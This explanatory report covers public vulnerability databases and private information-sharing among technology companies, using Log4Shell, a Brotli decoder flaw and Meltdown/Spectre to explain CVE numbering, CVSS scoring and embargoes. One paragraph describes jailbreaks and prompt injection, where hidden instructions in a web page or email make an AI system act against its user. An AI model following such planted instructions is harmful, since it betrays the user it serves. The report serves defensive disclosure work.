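# Vulnerability Databases and Information-Sharing Networks Among Technology Companies

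## What are vulnerability databases and sharing networks, and why do rival companies use them?

A vulnerability database is a public catalogue of known weaknesses in software and hardware, with a numbered entry for each one. An information-sharing network is a closed group of companies, often competitors, that warn one another about weaknesses and attacks, sometimes before the public hears of them. Technology companies use both because they build their products from many of the same parts. When one company finds a weakness in a shared part, its rivals' products usually have that weakness too.

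A fix that Google released for its Chrome web browser in December 2025, covered by SecurityWeek, illustrates the basic terms. The fault was in ANGLE, a graphics library. (A library is ready-made code that other programs build in.) ANGLE could access parts of the computer's memory that it was not supposed to. That is a *flaw*, the broadest of the terms: any condition or behaviour of a system that breaks its safety or security policy. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same definition for AI systems.

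ANGLE's flaw was also a *vulnerability*, because someone could use it to harm a product's confidentiality, integrity or availability by stealing data, altering it or stopping the product from working. The CVE Program, which runs the main public list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, defines the word this way. An *exploit* is the code or technique that takes advantage of a vulnerability, and Google had already seen one in use. The *patch* was the corrected code that Google sent out. Because attackers used the flaw before the patch was released, it was a *zero-day*, meaning that defenders had no days to prepare. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines a *zero day attack* slightly differently, as one that exploits a previously unknown vulnerability.

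Google's first notice rated the flaw as high severity but gave no description or number. The number, CVE-2025-14174, came later. Google may have withheld the details because Apple's browser engine, WebKit, also contains ANGLE, and the two companies appear to have coordinated their fixes.

### Why rivals have the same flaws

A larger case followed in October 2026. Google's Brotli compresses web pages so that they load faster. Its decoder, which unpacks the pages, had a vulnerability that let an attacker corrupt memory and possibly run their own code. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Node2Shell* that patches had come from Microsoft, Node.js (which runs JavaScript on servers) and the maintainers of Python packages. A day later, Zorz (2026) reported in *Brotli bug reaches far beyond Node.js (CVE-2026-111497)* that attacks were under way.

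The decoder is small and needs no other code to run, so programmers had copied it, along with the flaw, into database engines, font renderers and, according to OpenSourceMalware's *CVE-2026-111497 Brotli Bug Reaches Far Beyond Node.js* (2026), "plenty of things nobody remembers adding". Each copy needs its own fix, so updating Node.js doesn't fix a copy inside a database engine. OpenAI's Codex Security disclosed the flaw in a competitor's code, and a third company, Microsoft, had to patch its products.

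A vulnerability record that names only one affected product can mislead people responsible for the others. In 2023 attackers were exploiting a vulnerability in libwebp, an image library. Computer Weekly's *Google, Microsoft and Mozilla push browser updates to foil zero-day* reports a complaint that MITRE, which runs CVE, and others had wrongly labelled it a Chrome problem. Signal, Slack and Microsoft Teams also used the library, and anyone maintaining those programs who trusted the label had no reason to check them.

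Chips and protocols spread flaws in the same way. Two phone makers that buy the same flawed processor get the same weakness. A protocol is an agreed set of rules for how machines communicate, so a mistake in the rules affects every product that follows them correctly. NIST's *Vulnerabilities* quotes a CVE definition that covers hardware and includes changing a specification or removing a protocol entirely among its remedies.

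### A public record and a closed channel

Vulnerability databases are open, so a software maker, a customer and a company that sells scanning tools can all look up a number such as CVE-2026-111497 and know that they are talking about the same flaw. Sharing networks restrict access because a warning about a flaw that nobody has patched would help attackers as much as defenders. Members pass on such warnings under rules about who may see them and for how long. Networks also carry information that never becomes a database entry, such as reports of attempted break-ins and advice on how to stop them. The same flaw often goes through both, with a few companies working on the fix in private before a public record appears.

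The closed channels are older. On November 2, 1988, the Morris worm, a self-copying program written by a graduate student, began to spread across the networks that preceded today's internet, using four weaknesses. Researchers at MIT, Utah and Berkeley each took it apart and understood part of it. The network was so clogged that a warning from Harvard took 26 hours to reach MIT, three miles away, according to Communications of the ACM's *Computer Security*. Two computer scientists at DARPA, the US defence research agency, checked the fixes and passed them on.

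Within two weeks of the attack, DARPA had set up a Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University, with a coordination centre called CERT/CC. In its announcement that December, DARPA (1988) reasoned that no single organisation could maintain the expertise to respond alone, because there were too many kinds of network and computer. William Scherlis, one of the two scientists, later told Communications of the ACM that the aim was to give institutions a safe place to exchange information they would rather not publish. He also thought it was healthy that many such teams formed, since nobody would have trusted a single one enough. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a worldwide association of these teams, dates from 1990.

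Networks for whole industries came a decade later. President Clinton (1998), in *Presidential Decision Directives*, ordered officials to "strongly encourage" the owners of critical infrastructure to create an Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or ISAC. He left its design to the companies, but suggested the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as a model. The ISAC would have technical expertise and would neither regulate its members nor police them. The order, known as PDD-63, called for one centre, but industries built their own. Telecommunications had an ISAC by early 2000, according to NSTAC, the president's advisory committee on that industry. Nineteen technology companies announced the IT-ISAC in January 2001, according to Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*.

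CVE began with a problem at MITRE, a non-profit company that does technical work for the US government. MITRE protected its own network with tools from several vendors, and every tool came with its own list of vulnerabilities. Mann and Christey (1999), in *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities*, tried to count the known vulnerabilities in NFS, a system for sharing files over a network, but could not tell how many there were. One scanner had 13 separate checks, all citing the same six CERT advisories. One vendor's database returned 20 entries and another returned four.

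Organisations also used different names for the same vulnerability. *A Progress Report on the CVE Initiative* lists a dozen organisations that in 1998 had a dozen names for one hole in a phone-book program, from "http_escshellcmd" to "PHF Attacks–fun and games for the whole family". Without a common list, someone has to match entries between every pair of databases, which for twelve databases means 12 × 11 ÷ 2 = 66 sets of matches. A common list reduces this to twelve, because each database only has to be matched to the list.

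Mann and Christey deliberately proposed a minimal list, so that people could agree on names first and argue about classification later. They compared it to Lavoisier's table of 33 chemical elements, which chemists had for some eighty years before Mendeleev arranged the elements into a system. Because the list only linked other databases, it did not compete with the products that security vendors sold, which probably helps explain why the vendors joined. When CVE opened to the public in September 1999 with 321 entries, competing vendors staffed its conference booth together. By October 2024 it held more than 240,000 records, according to MITRE's *CVE Program Celebrates 25 Years of Impact in Cybersecurity*. The US government's National Vulnerability Database is built on the CVE list, as the CVE Program's *History* explains.

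### What a company gains and loses by sharing

A company that warns others about a weakness protects them but carries most of the risk itself. Customers may hear of the weakness and leave, someone may sue, or a competitor may learn something useful. Clinton's directive already called for studies of legal liability and of how to protect trade secrets. Information has also leaked, and Gal-Or and Ghose recount two cases involving CERT. In January 2003, the security firm Next Generation Software Services accused CERT of telling third parties, including potential competitors, about vulnerabilities the firm had reported. The firm eventually cut its ties with CERT. In the other case, a hacker intercepted CERT documents and posted the details of a flaw in Sun Microsystems software to a public mailing list.

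Even without such risks, a company may prefer to receive and not to give. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, model two firms that each want to keep the total of expected losses and security spending as low as possible. Firm 1 chooses its spending x₁ to minimise

P(x₁, θ₂x₂) · L₁ + x₁

where L₁ is its loss from a breach, P is the probability of one, x₂ is the other firm's spending, and θ₂, between 0 and 1, is the portion of its security knowledge that the other firm passes on.

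In the simplest version of the model, a dollar's worth of knowledge from the partner replaces a dollar of a firm's own spending. If each firm would spend $10 million alone and each shares half of what it knows, each spends x = 10 − 0.5x, or about $6.7 million. Both are as safe as before and spend a third less. In the general version, sharing can make a firm more or less safe. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a firm that receives information cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its probability of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is still better off, because its savings exceed the increase in its expected losses.

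All this assumes that somebody enforces the sharing. In Gordon and colleagues' model, when two firms can each choose how much to share, both share nothing. The more a firm tells its partner, the less the partner spends on security, and the less the partner then has to offer in return. The model deliberately leaves out reputation and rivalry, so a firm loses the same amount in a breach whether or not its competitor suffers one too. Free-riding alone is therefore enough to stop the sharing. They suggest charging each member for the others' losses, less a fixed subsidy, which requires the network to verify every member's losses. As evidence, they cite a 2002 survey in which fewer than 10% of respondents said they told an ISAC about security incidents, and about 48% said they told no one. These figures fit the prediction, but embarrassment would also explain them.

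Gal-Or and Ghose reach a more hopeful result by adding customers to their model. Two firms sell competing products, and each chooses how much to invest in security and how much information to share before setting prices. Sharing is risky because a report may leak and frighten buyers, but buyers also trust a firm more when they know it learns from a competitor. Under these assumptions, when one firm shares or invests more, the other does too, and large firms share more than small ones.

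Two firms also share more when customers can switch easily between their products. Information from one firm makes the other's product more attractive, so the other can charge more, and the first firm then faces less pressure to cut its own price. The first firm gains most from this when competition is strongest.

The result depends heavily on how customers react to sharing. If it put them off, the firms in the model would share nothing. The incentive also weakens if security costs grow with sales, because shared knowledge then lowers a competitor's costs and makes it more likely to undercut. Gal-Or and Ghose have in mind security vendors whose corporate clients know about the IT-ISAC. Someone choosing a browser seems less likely to know or care which warnings its maker passed on. Even when conditions favour sharing, firms share less than would be best for society.

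Neither paper tests its model on data, and both call for empirical studies. The free-riding argument seems strongest for the search for flaws, because a company that expects Google to examine a common library has less reason to pay for its own examination. The argument is weaker once someone has found a flaw, because the money is already spent and a company that depends on somebody else's library needs the library's maintainers to know about the flaw. Sharing the information can still put the sender's reputation and legal position at risk, but rules on secrecy and legal protection can reduce that risk.

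### Flaws in AI models

AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, are a different kind of product. They are programs whose behaviour depends on weights, which are numbers set by training rather than written by a programmer. Developers add safeguards, which are the training, filters and access rules meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and a universal jailbreak works across many kinds of request. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, and the system follows them against its user's interest. Some of these flaws affect many developers' systems at once, much as the Brotli flaw did. Yet Longpre and colleagues found that organisations that receive reports of AI flaws do not pass them on by default, so the finder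 has to tell each affected company separately, and many jailbreaks end up on social media instead.

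## How does a software flaw become a record in a public database?

Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to keep logs of what they do. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit, and developers have built it into thousands of programs. In July 2013 the volunteers accepted a feature that let Log4j look up data on other machines while writing a log entry. Log4j would also follow lookup instructions that came from strangers, a flaw that nobody reported to Apache for eight years. Programs often log whatever a user types, so an attacker could send text that made a program fetch code from the attacker's server and run it. The flaw's nickname is Log4Shell, and its number is CVE-2021-44228.

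### From a private email to a public record

On November 24, 2021, a security engineer at Alibaba's cloud business emailed Apache a description of the Log4j flaw, the location of the faulty code and a working demonstration. The CVE record credits the discovery to Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba. Most of the dates here come from the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the first inquiry by a US government panel set up to study major incidents.

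Apache supplied the software and was also a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation allowed to assign CVE numbers within an agreed scope. According to the Apache Software Foundation's *ASF Security Team*, no other group can assign numbers to flaws in Apache's projects. Apache therefore did not have to request a number from another organisation, and the CVE Program's *Apache Log4j2 JNDI features do not protect against attacker controlled LDAP* (2021) shows that it reserved one on November 26. Reserving a number gives the people working on a fix a name for the flaw, which they can use among themselves and in the announcement they are preparing. The reservation does not make the flaw public.

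Apache thought an embargo, an agreed period of secrecy, would be impractical because so many organisations used Log4j. Its volunteers worked on the fix in public from November 29, added it to the source code on December 5 and tagged a trial version the next day, without a security notice. Anyone who studied those changes could have worked out their purpose. On December 9 BoundaryX, a Chinese security company, posted a redacted screenshot of an exploit on WeChat, and the Alibaba engineer alerted Apache. The Cyber Safety Review Board considered it a reasonable guess that someone had found the flaw by reading the trial version, but could not confirm this.

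By then people on Twitter were reporting attacks. Apache moved up its release and published version 2.15.0 and the CVE number on December 10, 16 days after the first email. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a warning the same day. One technology company later found that someone had tried the exploit as early as December 1, apparently to test the engineer's demonstration. The board found no other use of the exploit before December 9.

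### Who assigns the number

ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, counted 510 CNAs in May 2026, nearly all spread across 42 countries. Many are suppliers like Apache. Others are research firms, national response teams or companies that run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. According to the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), CNAs pay no fee and sign no contract.

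Organisations called roots recruit and supervise the CNAs. Top-level roots supervise the roots and answer to the CVE Program's board. For years the only top-level roots were CISA and MITRE, and Apache falls under MITRE. ENISA became the third in December 2026, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *全球僅三家！歐盟網路安全局獲CVE最高管理權限* (2026).

A root steps in when a supplier won't assign a number or has no CNA, which wasn't the case for Log4Shell. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the CNA whose scope fits best, usually the supplier, gets the first chance to assign a number. If the vulnerability is already public and that CNA refuses or does not answer within 72 hours, a root has to judge whether the vulnerability is real. If it is, the root has at most another 72 hours to get someone else to assign a number, often a CNA of last resort, which takes cases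 that no other CNA covers.

The procedure is different while a vulnerability is still private. If the supplier denies that the vulnerability exists, the finder has to open a formal dispute. If the supplier admits it exists but declines to assign it a CVE ID, the finder can go straight to the CNA of last resort.

Anyone can ask MITRE to number a vulnerability, as long as they identify the product, say what kind of vulnerability it is and believe in good faith that it is real and new. MITRE looks for reasonable evidence but leaves it to the finder to deal with the supplier. Some disputes reach MITRE because the supplier only numbers bugs above a certain level of risk. MITRE covers as many vulnerabilities as it can, in little depth, because it would take a third party a lot of work to determine the severity and cause of each one.

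### What counts as one vulnerability

The current CNA rules took effect on August 25, 2026. Version 3.0 applied when Apache recorded Log4Shell, according to VulDB's *CNA Rules*. The current definition of a vulnerability covers exploitable weaknesses and also "a set of conditions or behaviors that allows the violation of" a security policy, which can be implicit. A product can therefore have a vulnerability even if its maker never promised in writing to prevent the attack.

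CNAs must often use their judgement to decide what counts as a vulnerability. They should normally accept a supplier's word that one exists. Unsafe default settings should usually count, but deliberately malicious software does not. Stealing or smashing a computer doesn't count either, though a way to bypass a lock that deletes data after several failed logins does. The type of technology, including AI, cannot by itself determine the answer. If a CNA still cannot decide after a good-faith effort, it should assign a number so that people have a way to discuss the problem.

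Counting bugs is difficult because one report may describe several bugs and one bug may be in hundreds of products. The main test is whether someone could fix each bug without fixing the other. If so, each gets its own CVE number. If data spills into the wrong part of memory only because a value in the program grew too large, the two mistakes depend on each other and get one CVE number. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) that cannot tell whether bugs are separately fixable should also assign only one.

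Products with the same bug share a number if they contain the same code. If each maker wrote its own code and made the same mistake, each product gets its own number. A flaw in a protocol gets a single number if there is no safe way to follow the protocol. If there is a safe way, each product that follows the protocol unsafely gets its own number.

Log4Shell got one number even though it affected products from Cisco, Oracle, Siemens and many others, because they all contained Apache's code. A company that replaces its copy of Log4j with a repaired one should cite Apache's number in its own notice and not request another. Researchers then went looking for more flaws in Log4j, and by the end of December the library had five numbers:

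| Number | Public in December 2021 | What it names | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2021-44228 | 10th | Log4Shell | Log4j 2.15.0 |
| CVE-2021-45046 | 14th | A gap in the first fix | Log4j 2.16.0 |
| CVE-2021-4104 | 14th | A similar flaw in the old 1.2 series | Move to Log4j 2 |
| CVE-2021-45105 | 18th | A way to stop the program from working | Log4j 2.17.0 |
| CVE-2021-44832 | 28th | A way to run code by changing Log4j's settings file | Log4j 2.17.1 |

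The first fix was incomplete only under certain non-default settings, according to NVD's *CVE-2021-45046*. In such a case, today's rules let a CNA assign a new number or use the old one. A new number seems more useful to defenders, because a company that had installed 2.15.0 and crossed Log4Shell off its list would otherwise have little reason to look again. The flaw in the 1.2 series was in a different component and affected only programs configured to use it, according to NVD's *CVE-2021-4104*. Apache had stopped supporting that series in 2015, but flaws in unsupported products can still get numbers.

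### What a record contains

A CNA must name at least one product that is or may be affected, give the type or cause of the vulnerability, describe the vulnerability in English, and link to at least one public source other than the record itself. It should also list the repaired versions. Once it has made a number public, it has 72 hours to publish the record. The rules do not require a severity score, and Apache described the severity in the Log4Shell record only as "critical".

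The Log4Shell record lists one affected product, Apache Log4j2. People who own other products that contain Log4j, such as some Cisco devices, have to find that out elsewhere, for instance in the notices it links to from Cisco, Intel, Debian and dozens of others. It also links to a list of affected software that CISA compiled. The Cyber Safety Review Board noted that nobody had a complete list of the programs that contained Log4j, which slowed defenders down.

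Apache classified the type of mistake using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's catalogue of the kinds of error that lead to vulnerabilities. A CWE number identifies a recurring kind of programming mistake, rather than one hole in particular code as a CVE number does. Apache listed three for Log4Shell. CWE-502 means that a program rebuilds data from an untrusted source without checking that the result is valid. CWE-20 is the broader failure to check input properly, and CWE-400 is the failure to limit the use of resources such as memory. A company can use these labels to count how many of its vulnerabilities come from the same kind of mistake and change how its programmers work.

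Other organisations then add to the CNA's record. The NVD, which NIST runs, analyses published records and has ordinarily added a severity score, a CWE label and a list of affected products in a standard format, the Common Platform Enumeration (CPE). The CPE name for Log4j 2.14.1 begins "cpe:2.3:a:apache:log4j:2.14.1". A scanning tool can compare such names with an inventory of a company's software, which it cannot do reliably with an English description. NIST has cut this work back as the number of records has grown.

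CISA, one of the CVE Program's authorised data publishers, adds information directly to the record. Its part of the Log4Shell record holds a severity score, the date CISA confirmed attacks, and three values that help an organisation decide how fast to act.

### Working out the severity

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) turns eight judgements about a vulnerability into a number from 0 to 10. FIRST, the association of response teams, maintains it. An analyst chooses a value for each judgement and writes the choices as a string of codes called the vector. Log4Shell's vector in version 3.1 consists of the eight codes in the first column below.

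| Code | What the analyst judges | Log4Shell | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV:N | Where an attacker has to be | Anywhere on the network | 0.85 |
| AC:L | How far success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Hardly at all | 0.77 |
| PR:N | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None | 0.85 |
| UI:N | Whether another person has to do something | No | 0.85 |
| S:C | Whether the harm can extend past the flawed component's own security boundary | Yes | Selects the formula |
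| C:H | Loss of confidentiality | High | 0.56 |
| I:H | Loss of integrity | High | 0.56 |
| A:H | Loss of availability | High | 0.56 |

The last three weights are combined first:

1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.915

Because the harm can spread past the component, the impact is

7.52 × (0.915 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.915 − 0.02)¹⁵ ≈ 6.05

The first four weights give the exploitability, which measures how easy the attack is:

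8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

When harm can spread, the formula multiplies the sum of the two by 1.08, which gives about 10.7. The maximum CVSS score is 10, so Log4Shell scores 10.0. NVD's analysts gave it the same score in 2021.

A single judgement can change the score noticeably. If the analyst decided that the harm stayed within Log4j's own boundary, the impact would be 6.42 × 0.915 ≈ 5.87, without the multiplier, and the total of 9.76 would round up to 9.8. If the attack depended on unusual conditions, the second weight would fall from 0.77 to 0.44 and the score to 9.0. Apache first rated CVE-2021-45046, the gap in the first fix, at 3.7, when it thought attackers could only use it to stop a program from working. The vulnerability itself did not change, but Apache raised the score to 9.0, with the same vector as in the second example, after researchers learned that attackers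 could also run code.

FIRST released CVSS 4.0 in November 2023. It dropped the judgement about whether harm can spread, which analysts had interpreted inconsistently. Analysts now rate the harm to the vulnerable system and to other systems separately. They also distinguish the difficulty of getting past defences from conditions that have to be present, such as a particular setting. A table replaced the formula for calculating scores. It is based on experts' ranking of 270 groups of similar vectors by severity, with small adjustments within each group. Scores also have labels, such as CVSS-B for the basic score alone and CVSS-BT for one that also accounts for whether an exploit exists.

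### What to fix first

At the CVE Program's July 2026 forum, Ray Carney of the security company Tenable pointed out that a CVE record identifies a vulnerability but does not show whether an organisation should deal with it first. The basic CVSS score helps only partly, because it measures how bad and how easy an attack could be, but not whether attacks are happening or how important the vulnerable machine is. Log4Shell received the highest possible score, yet the Cyber Safety Review Board found less exploitation by mid-2022 than many experts had predicted. The board added that the true level was hard to know because many organisations did not collect data on such attacks.

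CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog (KEV) lists vulnerabilities that attackers have used. CISA began it in November 2021 and told civilian federal agencies to fix each entry by a set date. An entry needs a CVE number, reliable evidence of attacks and a clear remedy. CISA added Log4Shell on December 10, 2021, the day its CVE record was published. A listing is strong evidence that a vulnerability is dangerous, but absence from the catalog proves little, because CISA can add a vulnerability only after someone has been attacked, noticed the attack and reported it.

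For the many vulnerabilities with no known attacks, FIRST publishes a daily forecast called the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS). A statistical model, fitted to records of past attacks, estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. The estimate covers the internet as a whole, so the probability may be quite different for a company with unusual enemies or products. Firm evidence of attacks, as with Log4Shell, should outweigh the forecast.

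Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute developed with CISA, replaces the score with a tree of questions that leads to an action. CISA answers three of these questions in its part of the CVE Program's Log4Shell record: exploitation is active, attackers can automate the attack, and a successful attack gives them total control. The remaining question, whose answer no shared record can contain, is how much the affected system matters to the organisation's work and to public well-being. If it matters little, CISA's tree ends at "Attend", meaning that the organisation should involve managers and fix the flaw sooner than usual. If it matters moderately or a lot, the tree ends at "Act", meaning that the organisation should fix the flaw as soon as possible.

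None of these systems installs a patch. One US cabinet department told the Cyber Safety Review Board that it had spent 33,000 hours responding to the Log4j vulnerability. The board expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in use for a decade or longer.

### Databases that speak the language of packages

Programmers usually install Log4j by listing it as a package in a file, and a tool then downloads it along with any other packages it needs. Java packages mostly come from a repository called Maven Central, Python packages from PyPI, and JavaScript packages from npm. A CVE record written for people who buy whole products does not always name the package listed in a programmer's file.

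GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, runs an advisory database organised by package. Its Log4Shell entry lists the CVE number, GitHub's own identifier (GHSA-jfh8-c2jp-5v3q), the affected Maven package (org.apache.logging.log4j:log4j-core) and the exact ranges of vulnerable versions. GitHub can therefore check a project's package list automatically and tell its owners which version to install.

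Google launched OSV (Open Source Vulnerabilities) in 2021. It collects advisories from GitHub and from the communities around individual programming languages, in a common format that states which version introduced a flaw and which version fixed it. An entry can also point to the exact change in the source code, which helps people who build a program from unreleased code. OSV can publish an entry before the flaw has a CVE number.

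These databases are better than CVE for checking whether a project is affected, because they use the same names as programmers' tools. They mostly cover open-source packages, so they are little help to the owner of a router. They also tend to miss code copied by hand. For example, if a project contains a pasted copy of the Brotli decoder, its package list has no Brotli entry for a tool to find.

### Where the data goes wrong

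CVE gave each vulnerability one name, but the name of the affected product still varies between databases. Log4j is "Apache Log4j2" in Apache's record, "apache:log4j" in NVD's format, "log4j-core" on GitHub, and "Apache Log4j" in the Chinese database entry reproduced by CIRCL, an incident response centre in Luxembourg. Anyone combining these sources has to know that all four names refer to the same library. At the CVE Program's forum, Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat described how inconsistent names and missing identifiers produce false alarms that staff have to check by hand. Olandt recommended package URLs, which are standard addresses that state a package's source and name. More CVE records could include them.

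Version numbers cause similar trouble. Apache's description of Log4Shell covers versions "through 2.15.0", but the machine-readable part of the same record marks 2.15.0 as unaffected. A person reading the description would think that release is affected, while a scanner using the data would not flag it. The field for the end of the version range contains "log4j-core*", a component name. Apache last edited its part of the record in April 2023. The CVE Program's current rules forbid a description that contradicts the rest of a record, but the program does not apply rule changes to records that are already public.

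Experts disagree about the type of mistake as well. In NVD's *CWE Statistics for Apache Software Foundation as of 01/30/2021* (2021), NIST compared its labels with Apache's for 25 vulnerabilities and found that 18 matched, or 72%. In one mismatch, Apache had chosen CWE-126, for reading past the end of a block of memory, and NIST had chosen the vaguer CWE-20. The sample is small and comes from one CNA, and NIST noted that some of its own labels dated from before it began such comparisons. CVE Find's *CVE-2021-44228*, which gathers data from several sources, gives Log4Shell a fourth label, CWE-917, for text that a program wrongly treats as an instruction. This is arguably closer to what went wrong than any of the three labels Apache chose.

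Severity scores vary even when everyone uses the same system. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder et al., 2024) surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they rated several common types of vulnerability inconsistently. When 59 of them rated the same vulnerabilities again later, 68% gave a different severity. If a company promises to fix everything above 9.0 within a week, whether a flaw meets that threshold therefore depends partly on who scored it and when. The vector is more useful than the number alone because a reader can see which judgement two analysts disagreed about.

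Many records have no score from the supplier. RadicalNotion.AI's *What is the apache CNA?* counted 1,788 records from Apache since 2016 and found a CVSS score in 7.3% of them and a CWE label in 61.6%. The count comes from a vendor and is rough. Its list of Apache's most frequent products includes both "airflow" and "Apache Airflow", which are the same program, and Debian Linux, which Apache does not make. Apache often rates severity in words, as it did for Log4Shell, so a flaw without a score may still have been assessed, but tools that sort by score can't rank it.

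Suppliers know their own code best, and Alec Summers of MITRE told CyberScoop that they are increasingly providing details such as the root cause themselves. To check whether this is working, CISA suggested in its September 2026 framework measuring what share of records meet set quality criteria and how often CNAs have to correct records after publication. *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the framework contains no targets or deadlines for either measure.

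## How do companies warn each other before a flaw is public?

Suppliers usually try to keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready, although Apache repaired Log4j in the open. In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the people who can fix it, they prepare a fix under an embargo, and everyone publishes at an agreed time.

CERT/CC, the coordination centre that DARPA set up after the Morris worm, has handled tens of thousands of these cases. Art Manion, then its technical manager for vulnerability analysis, told US senators in *Written Testimony of Art Manion* (2018) that disclosure between one researcher and one supplier was "largely a solved problem". He considered disclosure among many suppliers unsolved.

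### Who hears first

Manion advises warning companies in the order of the supply chain. The finder or a coordinator first tells the suppliers that wrote the faulty code or designed the faulty chip. Companies that build the part into their own products come next, because they need time to adapt the fix and test it. In rare cases, a third round of warnings goes to cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure, response teams and ISACs, partly to keep the services people need to download patches running.

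When a flaw is in a shared library such as Log4j, one supplier writes the fix and the companies that use the library wait for it. Fixes for a protocol flaw are harder to coordinate, because every company that wrote its own implementation needs its own fix. A company that finishes early has to wait for the rest, since its patch would show attackers where to look in everyone else's products.

Failing to tell the others can also cause harm. In its *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020), FIRST gives the example of httpoxy, a flaw in the way web servers pass data to programs. Someone found it in 2001 and others rediscovered it many times, but nobody investigated it across different companies' software until 2016, when an exploit was already in use. That investigation led to 14 CVE numbers.

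A finder who can't reach every supplier can ask a coordinator for help. Longpre and colleagues note that CERT/CC accepts reports about any company's product and lets the finder stay anonymous. A coordinator works out which suppliers probably have the flaw, sends them the report, gives a technical opinion when the finder and a supplier disagree, and may publish its own advisory. Manion doubted that a single global coordinator could handle every large case. CERT/CC instead works with counterparts in countries such as Japan, Finland and the Netherlands.

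### Agreeing on a date

An embargo is usually an informal promise. CERT/CC's *Embargo Management Process Model* distinguishes it from a non-disclosure agreement, a contract that takes too long to negotiate with every company in a fast-moving case. The model is part of Vultron, a protocol that CERT/CC's Allen Householder set out in *Designing Vultron* (2022). CERT/CC hopes that the makers of disclosure software will build Vultron into their products, so that different companies' tools can follow the same case.

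CERT/CC's *Vultron Process Models* divides a case into three connected processes. In report management, each participant records what it has done with the report, such as checking it, accepting it for work or closing it. The case state covers the facts: which suppliers know about the flaw, which have a fix, whether the public knows, and whether attacks have begun. Embargo management deals with the date of publication. All participants share one embargo, which is always in one of five states:

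| State | Meaning | Possible next steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | There is no embargo | Someone proposes a date |
| Proposed | The participants are considering a date | They accept it (Active), reject it (None) or propose another |
| Active | They have agreed to keep quiet until the date | Someone proposes a new date (Revise), or the embargo ends (Exited) |
| Revise | They are considering a new date, and the old one still holds | They accept or reject it (Active either way), propose another, or the embargo ends (Exited) |
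| Exited | The embargo is over | Anyone may publish |

CERT/CC recommends that a supplier accept the embargo a finder offers before asking for a longer one, because a short embargo is usually better than none. For example, if the finder offers 45 days and the supplier wants 90, a supplier that accepts first still has 45 days if the finder refuses to extend. If it rejects the offer instead, the finder is free to publish while they negotiate.

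Embargoes can also end early. A supplier may publish by accident, attackers may start using the flaw, or a finder may give up on a supplier that never answers. FIRST suggests that sharing groups could expel members who leak. It also describes a compromise when secrecy is hard to keep, which is to announce that a fix is coming without describing the flaw. On April 28, 2016, the team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, gave users five days to prepare by announcing that it would fix several serious flaws on May 3.

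### Meltdown and Spectre

Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions a program will need next and running them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the result, but traces remain in its cache, a small store of fast memory. In 2017 Jann Horn of Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws, showed that an attacker could use those traces to read passwords and encryption keys. An attacker renting space on a cloud computer could read another customer's data. Other researchers independently found the same flaws, which are called Meltdown and Spectre. Google's *Today's CPU vulnerability* (2018) lists Intel, AMD and Arm among the makers of affected processors.

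Arm learned of them on June 1, 2017. Project Zero normally gives suppliers 90 days before it discloses a flaw, so the deadline would have fallen in August. After consulting the companies, it moved disclosure to January 9, 2018, making the planned embargo 222 days long.

Intel (2018) wrote to House committee leaders that a core group of companies worked on the fixes first. Intel then gave certain computer makers and cloud providers the information they needed to test and install the fixes. These customers had to agree to keep the information confidential, so this embargo was more formal than the one in CERT/CC's model.

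Arm also decided whom to tell based on who could help, according to the *Testimony of Joyce Kim* (2018), its chief marketing officer. Within ten days, Arm told the companies that design their own processors around its architecture, because only they could check their designs. It told the companies that manufacture processors designed entirely by Arm in January 2018, because Arm was preparing the fixes for them.

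The secret came out partly through the work of fixing the flaw. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, work in public, so they published their Meltdown fix with a different but plausible explanation. The fix slowed computers down, but Linus Torvalds, who leads the project and normally resists such changes, accepted it. *The effect of Meltdown and Spectre in our communities* (Edge, 2018) reports a panel discussion at which Google's Kees Cook described outsiders' reaction: "Wow, Linus is happy with this, something is terribly wrong".

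Microsoft was testing similar changes in Windows in November and December. On January 2, The Register's *'Kernel memory leaking' Intel processor design flaw forces Linux, Windows redesign* (2018) connected the two companies' work to a flaw in Intel's chips. Google published the next day, six days early, because it thought the speculation made attacks more likely.

### The companies and agencies left out

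CERT/CC and US-CERT, the US government's response team, both learned of the flaws from the public announcement. Intel said it had planned to brief governments before January 9. It argued that telling more technology companies would probably not have sped up the fixes and would have made a leak more likely.

Senators were unhappy to learn that Huawei had heard before their own government. Of the companies they had asked, only IBM reported contacting the US government beforehand, according to MeriTalk (2018). Microsoft has a programme that warns governments five days before publication, but that warning would have come too late because, as Manion pointed out, this leak came six days before the planned date.

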